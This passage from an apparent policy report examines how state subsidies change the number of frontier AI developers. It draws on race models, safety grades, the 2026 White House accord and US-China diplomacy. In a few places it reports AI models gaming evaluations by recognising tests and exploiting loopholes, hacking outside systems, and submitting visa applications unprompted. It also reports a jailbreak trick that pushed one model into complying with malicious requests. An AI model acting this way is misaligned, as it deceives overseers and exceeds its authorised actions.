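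Suppose remaining a frontier developer is worth 2 to a company and becoming a service company is worth 3. If a city offers it 1.5 either way, remaining is worth 3.5 and switching is worth 4.5, so it still switches. If the city pays the 1.5 only for training a new base model, remaining is worth 3.5 and switching is worth 3, so it remains a frontier developer. Most local support rewards jobs, offices and investment, which a service company can provide as well as a frontier developer can. Such support is therefore less able to increase the number of frontier developers than it was to increase the number of shipyards.

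### More entrants, slower exit and faster followers

State money can raise the number of frontier developers by helping new ones start, delaying the exit of existing ones, or helping those behind the frontier catch up. In shipbuilding, nearly all the measured effect came through entry. Entry subsidies still work in Chinese technology sectors where a first product is fairly cheap to make. According to Wang, more than 150 companies began making humanoid robots within two years of the industry ministry's guidelines.

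Frontier AI had a similar rush of entrants in 2023, when training was much cheaper, but the strongest Chinese entrants relied mostly on private money. Some of that money came indirectly from the state, so state funding probably increased entry, though there is not enough evidence to estimate by how much. A city would now have to spend far more to start a developer that could reach the frontier.

Evidence that subsidies delay exit is easier to find in AI than in the shipyard figures. Five cities funded Zhipu in 2025, when it might otherwise have cut its research. If subsidies keep one or two developers from leaving, that is a large share of a field of eight, though it would be a small share of 84 shipyards.

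State help for followers could matter more from now on. It only has to move a developer from, say, fifteen months behind the leader to ten, so it doesn't require a new company or a failing one. South Korea's planned frontier programme is mainly an attempt to narrow the gap in this way. Copying makes this more feasible than in shipbuilding, but the high cost of each new generation of models makes it harder to repeat.

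Chipmaking suggests how difficult it may be for a subsidized follower to reach the frontier. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put the state-backed chipmaker SMIC about five years behind the leaders in advanced logic chips. It quotes the analyst Dan Hutcheson, who said that Chinese companies were two generations behind ten years earlier and still two generations behind five years later. Export controls explain part of the gap, and keeping pace with a moving frontier is an achievement. But a follower that keeps pace from too far back never adds to the number of frontier developers, even though its sponsor has to pay more for each generation.

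## What models of AI races say about the number of developers

Models of AI races take the number of developers as given and predict how fast and how carefully each will work. State money may have kept one or two extra developers at the frontier. These models give the most precise reasons for thinking that an extra developer adds to racing pressure, the incentive to move faster because rivals may get ahead. Their numerical results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, so the predicted direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

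### Skill, skimped safety and extra teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

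A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose e is 0.5, the leader's skill is 0.7 and the runner-up's is 0.6. If the leader chooses safety of 0.4, its score is 0.3, and the runner-up can win with safety just under 0.3. Winning is then worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the runner-up undercuts the leader. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.2, where the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, and it can choose complete safety once its lead reaches e.

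Extra teams raise the danger because they tend to shrink the leading team's advantage. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. When that maximum is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with e of 0.5 and gives the chance of disaster.

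| What each team knows | Maximum skill of 1: two teams | Five teams | Maximum skill of 5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two only when skill matters a lot and each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'. In that case only unskilled teams take large risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Frontier developers learn a lot about one another from public tests of their models, so the bottom row probably describes them best, although they keep their newest models private.

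In this model, when everyone's skill is known, only the runner-up puts pressure on the leader. State money that keeps a distant third team in the race therefore does not affect safety. If the money turns that team into a close second, the leader becomes less careful.

An expected rescue could even make the race safer, because a developer that will survive losing has less reason to fear it. If a city's promise of rescue lowers the runner-up's e from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader in the example can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. But if the city's money also raises the runner-up's skill from 0.6 to 0.65, the lead halves and the leader's safety falls back to 0.2.

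*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a way to lower e without helping anyone catch up. Every developer promises in advance to donate part of any enormous profits, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the promise covers half the profits, and developers value a donated dollar at 80 cents, e falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.36, with the same number of teams.

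### When developers race at an expected loss

The teams in that model have no budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of mental work.

Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. As an invented example, two firms with 50 units each might put 60 per cent into speed, leaving each with 20 for safety. Five firms with 20 units each might put 80 per cent into speed, leaving each with 4, so the winner would have put a fifth as much into safety as the winner of the two-firm race.

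When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a safe win is worth 60 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, including those that didn't race. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the winner can expect 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100, or 28. If competition raises the chance to 40 per cent, the winner can expect −4, and all the firms would do better to stop. But a firm that stops alone still faces the danger from its rivals and can expect −40, so it would rather try to win. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she works.

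*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Uncertainty normally gives firms a reason to wait, but under some conditions the fear that a rival will take the whole prize makes them invest and deploy as fast as they can, even at a projected loss.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, but when there are more than the critical number, it makes a catastrophe more likely.

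This is probably because a firm's safety work protects only its own system. If there are two equal firms, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth protecting, so it gains from spending part of any extra money on safety. With ten equal firms, each has only a one in ten chance of winning, and most of the danger it faces comes from nine other systems it can't make safer, so it gains more from trying to finish first.

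The effect of state money therefore depends on whether it strengthens existing developers or creates another one. If there are only a few developers, giving all of them more money might fund safety as well as speed. Spending the same sum on a new developer adds a competitor and may take the field past the critical number. Nobody knows what that number is for real companies, or whether America's five developers and China's eight already exceed it.

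### What an extra developer does to the value of delay

The economist Gan (2026) quantified the effect of an extra developer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them.

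In this model, a developer slows down only if a month's delay cuts the risk by more than Nr + κ(N−1)π. N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of their value that profits lose by arriving a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent. The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead by 2.5. The prize, π, is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The rest goes to all the developers if there is no catastrophe.

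With three developers, π is 0.5. A developer that slows down by a month loses 2.75 per cent of its expected value: 0.25 per cent from waiting and 2.5 per cent from worse odds of winning the prize. But it removes only a third of the risk that would disappear if all three slowed down. A month's delay by everyone would therefore have to cut the risk by about 8.3 per cent, three times that loss, before any one developer would choose to slow down. Under a rule that bound all three, a cut of only 0.25 per cent would justify the delay, because no developer's odds of winning would fall.

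These percentages measure accumulated hazard, which is not quite the same as probability. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 1.39, and reducing that hazard by 0.083 lowers the chance to about 73 per cent. Three competing developers would thus pass up a month's delay that lowered the chance from 75 to 74 per cent.

| Developers | Nr, % a month | κ(N−1)π, % a month | Threshold, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
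|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In Gan's model, a fifth developer makes no further difference to the pace, because four already spend everything on capability research except the 5 per cent reserved for safety.

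Gan took the 18 months, the three developers and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a hypothetical scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. He then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. Because the model assumes that three developers race, it can't show that developers race. It can only be used to calculate how two or four would behave.

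A lower starting risk weakens the results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threshold for three developers is 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed pace.

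The effect on each developer's effort also depends on whether a new developer adds to the total hazard. In the table, four developers create no more total hazard than three would at the same pace. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the threshold is highest with three developers and falls to about 8.0 per cent with four and 7.5 per cent with five. Effort per developer can therefore fall as the number of developers rises, but total danger still grows in the cases Gan calculated, with up to five developers, because it has more sources. The second assumption seems closer to reality, since a new developer's models can go wrong too.

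Gan also assumes that each new developer has its own computing power, which implies that chips are plentiful. If chips are scarce, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, with its fixed pool of computing power, is a better description. More firms raise the danger in both models, so that result is more credible than either model's numerical estimates.

In Gan's model, developers respond to greater safety efforts by speeding up capability research, which limits the benefit. If all three developers devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. He expects the same weakness in the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not the speed of development.

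Restraint by one developer also achieves little compared with a common rule. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is close to the 53 per cent in the table for two developers, so a developer that slows down almost completely reduces the risk nearly as much as one that exits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such restraint, because in their model a firm that convinces its rivals it will move cautiously leads them to slow down as well.

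### Cheaper computing and support for one developer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds subsidies to a race model. The subsidies lower the price of computing power, much like the vouchers that some Chinese cities issue. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves its chance of winning but may also make its system harder to keep safe.

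The effect of cheaper computing for everyone on safety depends on how strongly safety responds to computing power (α), how strongly performance responds (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). Cheaper computing raises safety if θ is less than α/β and lowers it if θ is greater.

The reason is that doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power of α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise when θ is below 1 and fall when it is above 1. A developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of four to one) improves to 83 per cent if θ is 0.5 but falls to 77 per cent if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so it is hard to say whether doubling both kinds of spending would make a disaster from frontier AI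 more or less likely.

A modest subsidy for a single developer can lower safety, but a very large one can reduce the risk of disaster to whatever level the sponsor chooses. Once rivals can no longer compete, the subsidised developer doesn't need to keep improving performance and can use its cheap computing power for safety. Few governments could give a developer that large a lead in a world market.

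The effect of support also depends on which developer receives it. If performance makes safety much harder, the sponsor usually does better to help the more productive developer, because a wider lead gives that developer room for precautions. Helping a weaker developer catch up leads both to take fewer precautions. This is less of a problem when safety and performance go together, as with self-driving cars that nobody will buy unless they are safe. Supporting the more cautious developer helps reliably only if it is much more cautious than its rivals, since a small difference in caution may not offset the added risk of a closer race.

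Governments outside the United States have mostly supported developers that trail the leaders, which is the riskier choice if θ is high. But Jensen and colleagues hold the number of developers fixed, so their results cover subsidies that strengthen an existing developer. They don't show what happens when a subsidy keeps a developer from exiting.

### When another developer need not add danger

In Gan's model, the number of developers would stop affecting the pace if they all published their findings about capabilities immediately. No developer could get ahead, so they would no longer compete for the prize. Each developer's research would also speed up all the others, so each developer would have to consider the whole hazard, not just its own part. The threshold would fall to r, or 0.25 per cent a month, for any number of developers.

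Real open-weight releases fall well short of this, because a developer that publishes a finished model has already had a head start and may keep the research behind the model private. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who can use whatever a country's developers publish. Openness can also reduce the number of developers, as DeepSeek's free model did in China.

Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately first. The first to release wins more customers, but its experience shows the other firm whether the technology is safe, because their systems are similar. When private testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release first, even though they would earn more in total if both released immediately.

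As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing it too early to releasing it too little. At still higher levels of danger, both wait, as they would if they were acting together. However, in the model a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm, which would not be possible after a loss of control.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that two firms can restrain each other without any agreement. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and equally advanced firms can pause to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last.

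In Gan's model, developers race despite great danger partly because each has to choose one research share for the whole period, so none can respond when a rival speeds up. Whether developers can respond to each other also helps explain why these models give different results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's skill. Their teams choose only once, so knowing about a rival may tempt them to skimp on safety but can't help them respond if the rival cheats.

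The length of the race may matter more than the number of developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated developers that copy whichever behaviour earns the most. Unsafe development usually spreads when the final prize is close. When the prize is far off, income along the way matters more, and safe developers do better.

Han and colleagues modelled a short race in which unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. They found that when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers drift towards unsafe work even though all of them would be better off working safely. Below that range, unsafe work is better for the group too, and above it, developers come to work safely without regulation. The pattern is similar with more than two developers.

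State money could also add a developer that makes the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public entrant can improve the outcome in some circumstances. A government project that put safety first would offer a safer route to AGI and could lead private firms to take more care. The sponsors in the earlier sections mostly had other aims, such as jobs, local offices or models close to the world's best. Their money can't be expected to have this effect unless they also require caution.

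### Developers that trail

Race models mostly assume that developers are equals, but state money often supports a developer that is behind. How much this follower affects the leaders depends on its remaining chance of winning. With Gan's value of κ, a developer that arrives a year after two tied leaders still has about a one in six chance of winning the prize, so the leaders cannot ignore it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leaders could ignore the follower completely if they knew its skill.

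*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a leader and a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's findings. The paper distinguishes this gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A follower with a lot of computing power might cover the same ground in three months. A subsidy can therefore increase the pressure on a leader before the gap between the two developers' published models changes.

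The follower in that model can also cause a catastrophe itself, even if it never takes the lead. It keeps going at full speed when the leader slows down, and only its own safety knowledge reduces the hazard from its AI systems.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In the experiment, 338 people played an online game in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward by one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Both players earned 2 if they both chose Unsafe and 1 if they both chose Safe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

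The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which was split if the players tied. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. That risk reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent for a player who always chose Unsafe, depending on the version of the game.

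Neither of the main preregistered predictions held up. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. When the players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

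The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates show a slight opposite pattern, in which those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

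The rules also gave trailing players little to lose. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payments with no risk unless he caught up. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent and an opponent who always chose Unsafe, a player could expect about 5 in total from always choosing Safe and 27 from always choosing Unsafe. A developer with a soft budget constraint is in a somewhat similar position because its sponsor bears part of the loss if a gamble fails. But no player in the experiment had a sponsor, and one player's setback never hurt the other, whereas a real catastrophe could hurt everyone.

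A trailing developer could still add to racing pressure if it cut corners and the leader did the same in response. Two-player games make this plausible because the players react to each other, but they can't show what happens when a third company joins two strong leaders. The leader can also choose to pause. In one of the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower always races, while the leader advances until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up.

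Zhipu and perhaps StepFun are the developers that most plausibly needed state money to stay at the frontier. They probably add little to the pressure on the American leaders, because Moonshot, which seems not to have needed state money, would have challenged those leaders anyway. South Korea's frontier programme could add more pressure if it succeeds. But even a follower that no leader worries about trains models that could cause harm, and if each developer adds its own risk, keeping that follower in the race raises the total risk.

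## Safety work and agreements among many developers

The race models treat safety as a quantity that each developer chooses, but real developers seldom publish such a figure. Accounting rules do not define safety spending, and there appear to be no comparable figures for what state-backed and private developers spend on it, in China or in the United States. Developers publish safety plans and test results, and outsiders grade some of them.

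### What developers disclose

The totals in company accounts are too broad to show how much developers spend on safety. Anthropic's $8.945 billion computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 covers everything from running experiments to answering customers' questions, and Zhipu's 2.13 billion yuan of research spending in the same period is just as mixed. Even a company that wanted to separate out its safety spending would struggle. Training a model to refuse to help with a weapon is plainly safety work, but training it to follow instructions reliably serves safety and also makes the model easier to sell.

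In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received that share.

Developers publish safety plans more often than they publish what they spend on safety. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they intend to manage risks as their models improve. Most of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary. The report also warns that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A developer could therefore learn less from testing than it did last year, even if it spent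 more.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks outside experts to grade developers on their tests, plans and governance.

| Developer | Main source of money in 2025 | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Customers and investors | C | C+ |
| Google | Its other businesses | C− | C |
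| xAI | Investors | D | D |
| Meta | Its other businesses | D | D |
| Zhipu | Investors, including five cities | F | D |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund | F | D |
| Alibaba | Its other businesses | Not graded | D− |

Zhipu received its city funding between March and July 2025, and its safety grade had risen from F to D by December. DeepSeek's grade rose by the same amount, although it had no city funding at the time. The grades give no evidence that city funding improved or reduced safety. However, they partly depend on disclosure, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly.

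Direct tests of the models avoid that problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI has a national interest in such a result, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Because DeepSeek is privately funded, the result provides little evidence about the effects of state money.

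The American developers Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported in August that officials and companies were discussing a framework for government review of frontier models before launch, with no plan to publish the details. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release the framework.

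### Price wars and secure budgets

Some people expect a price war to leave developers with nothing to spend on safety. Others argue that a secure budget, such as one from a state sponsor, allows a developer to be careful. A small example shows when each view could be right.

Suppose a precaution costs 4 and lowers the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. The accident would cost the developer 50, so the precaution saves it 5 on average and is worth taking. A developer with only 20 left to lose saves just 2, because it would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage, so it skips the precaution. Funding that keeps the developer financially healthy can correct this. But if the sponsor would also pay half the cost of an accident, even a healthy developer saves only 2.5 and skips the precaution. Funding that covers losses from poor sales can therefore help safety, while an expected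 rescue from the developer's own accidents makes it worse.

The price war does not seem to have made safety work unaffordable. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu sold API access for slightly less than it cost to provide, but because investors were covering its losses, it still spent about 1.59 billion yuan on research. One per cent of that would have been about 16 million yuan. A developer in this position could pay for a safety team if its managers or investors wanted one.

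Secure budgets have not guaranteed caution either. Meta and Google both draw on large profits from other businesses, yet Meta got a D for safety and Google got a C. Anthropic got the best grade, although its investors could have stopped funding it at any round. There are too few developers to isolate the effect of money, but the comparison suggests that founders' aims and customers' demands matter at least as much.

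Needing money soon may still push a developer to hurry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned in those months, though that account doesn't link the decision to its finances. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said the company would delay its stock listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay has a cost, since an early listing would have brought in money.

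Customers can also make safety profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells several competing companies access to its model, which they use in their own products. A company that makes its chatbot less prone to costly mistakes can take business from the others, so these companies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer, however, may invest too little. If safety training would cost it 10 and save its customers 16, but it could recover only half the saving through higher fees, it would earn back only 8 and so wouldn't do the training.

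Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. In one case, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market. A state that covered the developer's losses could keep it in the market under the same standard. This is the best argument for combining public money with strict rules, provided the developer has to meet them.

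State funders do not appear to attach many safety conditions to their money. The conditions on local funding in China mostly concern headquarters, local spending and stock listings. South Korea's contest had no separate score for safety, although its outside experts could consider it. Unpublished contracts may contain safety terms.

A city acting alone would also find such terms hard to impose. Suppose it offers a developer 100 million yuan on condition that the developer spends 10 million on outside testing. If a rival city offers 95 million with no condition, the developer gains 5 million by moving. If the national government put the same condition on every guidance fund, the developer could not escape it by moving.

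### Why thirteen is harder than five

Five American and about eight Chinese frontier developers make 78 pairs of rivals, compared with ten pairs among the Americans alone. If every developer has to reassure every other that it is keeping an agreement, the work grows much faster than the number of developers. Using an outside inspector avoids most of this work, but the inspector still has to visit thirteen companies.

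Each extra developer that joins an agreement is also one more that might break it. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five American developers keep it is 77 per cent. For all thirteen developers, it is 51 per cent. Real breaches would probably not be independent, since a developer that suspects another of breaking the agreement has a reason to break it too.

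A city with a stake in one developer gets jobs and publicity if that developer moves ahead, and its residents bear only a tiny part of the harm from any worldwide disaster. So the city will want an agreement to bind other cities' developers more tightly than its own.

A national government can offset much of the added risk from having many developers if it polices its own. Suppose regulators stop four in five breaches before they matter. Each developer's chance of a successful breach then falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and the chance that none of the thirteen succeeds rises from 51 to 88 per cent.

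### China's hold over its developers

Shares give Beijing little direct control over the field. Different public bodies own stakes in different developers, and several of the eight have no traced public stake. Beijing has much more control over who may offer a service. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Developers also register these services with the authorities, who had accepted 346 by March 2025. The same rules apply to Zhipu, which has city shareholders, and to Alibaba.

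Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, a developer compiles at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The main risks listed in the standard include politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. China's national framework, revised in September 2025, also discusses people losing control of AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

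China's interim measures for generative AI services do not apply to a developer that builds a model without offering it to the Chinese public. The government can bind hundreds of services at once through these rules, but it has used them mainly to regulate content rather than the pace or danger of training.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments on other safety matters, which an industry alliance published in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their work. The signatories included both privately funded and city-funded developers, so differences in ownership did not prevent agreement. But the commitments carry no penalties, and the low grades a year later suggest that signing did not quickly change what outsiders could see.

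### The White House accord

The United States brought all its frontier developers into one agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

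Each signatory is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls this continued self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

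The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

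The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Gan adds that companies need not publish the results and face no penalty for missing a commitment. An auditor may also hesitate to criticise the company that chooses and pays it, particularly when the public will never see the report.

The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. If its audits made safety research more productive, developers in Gan's model would lose 26 to 34 per cent of the gain by moving faster. Requiring the same four steps by law would not change this, because each company would still choose its own speed.

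Some developers might accept a limit that applied to every developer. Mowshowitz concludes in his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The small number of American developers probably made the accord easier to sign, but its modest demands must have helped more. Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it after pitching the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. A text that one competitor writes and all the others accept within weeks is unlikely to restrict any of them much. Five developers and a willing president agreed on audits, but the accord does not address the harder question of speed.

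The task force has since become more active. It adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its first formal action came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A permanent body that responds to incidents could become a regulator, or at least give the companies a reason to keep their promises.

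### Two governments and thirteen developers

A deal between the United States and China would require agreement between two governments instead of thirteen developers. Each government would also weigh the risks to its whole population, while a developer mostly considers its own losses. But a government that represents its developers may also want them to win. In Gan's model, even two rivals race, so having fewer parties helps much less than an agreement on speed.

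The two countries have endorsed several of the same international texts, including two in 2026 that place no requirements on developers. In February, both joined 84 other countries in endorsing the New Delhi declaration on secure and trustworthy AI, which contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Later in the year, both endorsed a framework of the G20 group of large economies that favours light regulation and advises against new regulatory agencies.

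The broader positions of the United States and China are far apart. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation at the New Delhi summit presented "the rejection of global governance" as a way to protect national control of AI. In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the secretary-general called for a global system. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a forum that month, describes the two powers as moving further apart.

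Direct talks between presidents can achieve more when the subject is narrow. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement did not require any AI company to give up a product or delay a training run. A limit on frontier training would require such concessions, and the affected companies would lobby against it in Washington and Beijing.

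The two governments would also differ in how easily they could enforce a limit. Beijing already makes developers register public services and could extend that system to large training runs, although a city might try to shield its own company. Washington has so far relied on voluntary pledges and would probably need a new law. Each side would then have to trust the other's inspectors or send its own. State ownership does little to create that trust and may reduce it, because the regulator would be inspecting a company that its own government partly owns.

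### Fewer developers through mergers or conditions

Mergers reduce the number of parties to an agreement, but they don't necessarily reduce the danger, because a company that buys a rival can combine both sets of chips in one larger training run. Governments may also not welcome mergers. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, who said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". He gave this as a reason for competition authorities to leave the industry alone, and it would no longer apply if the five merged into two.

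Developers could instead pay a weaker rival to stop training base models. A competition regulator might well object, even if the developers wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. China's regulator objected when polysilicon makers planned to buy and close surplus plants.

Conditions on subsidies avoid that difficulty because the government imposes them. A ministry could lend a developer chips in stages and release each stage only after outside tests. South Korea's contest already had reviews every six months, so adding a safety test would have been simple. Such conditions work only if the ministry is willing to withhold chips. A soft budget constraint therefore weakens safety conditions as well as financial ones, since a government that has staked its prestige on a single developer may keep supplying it even if it fails the tests.

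### What competition law allows

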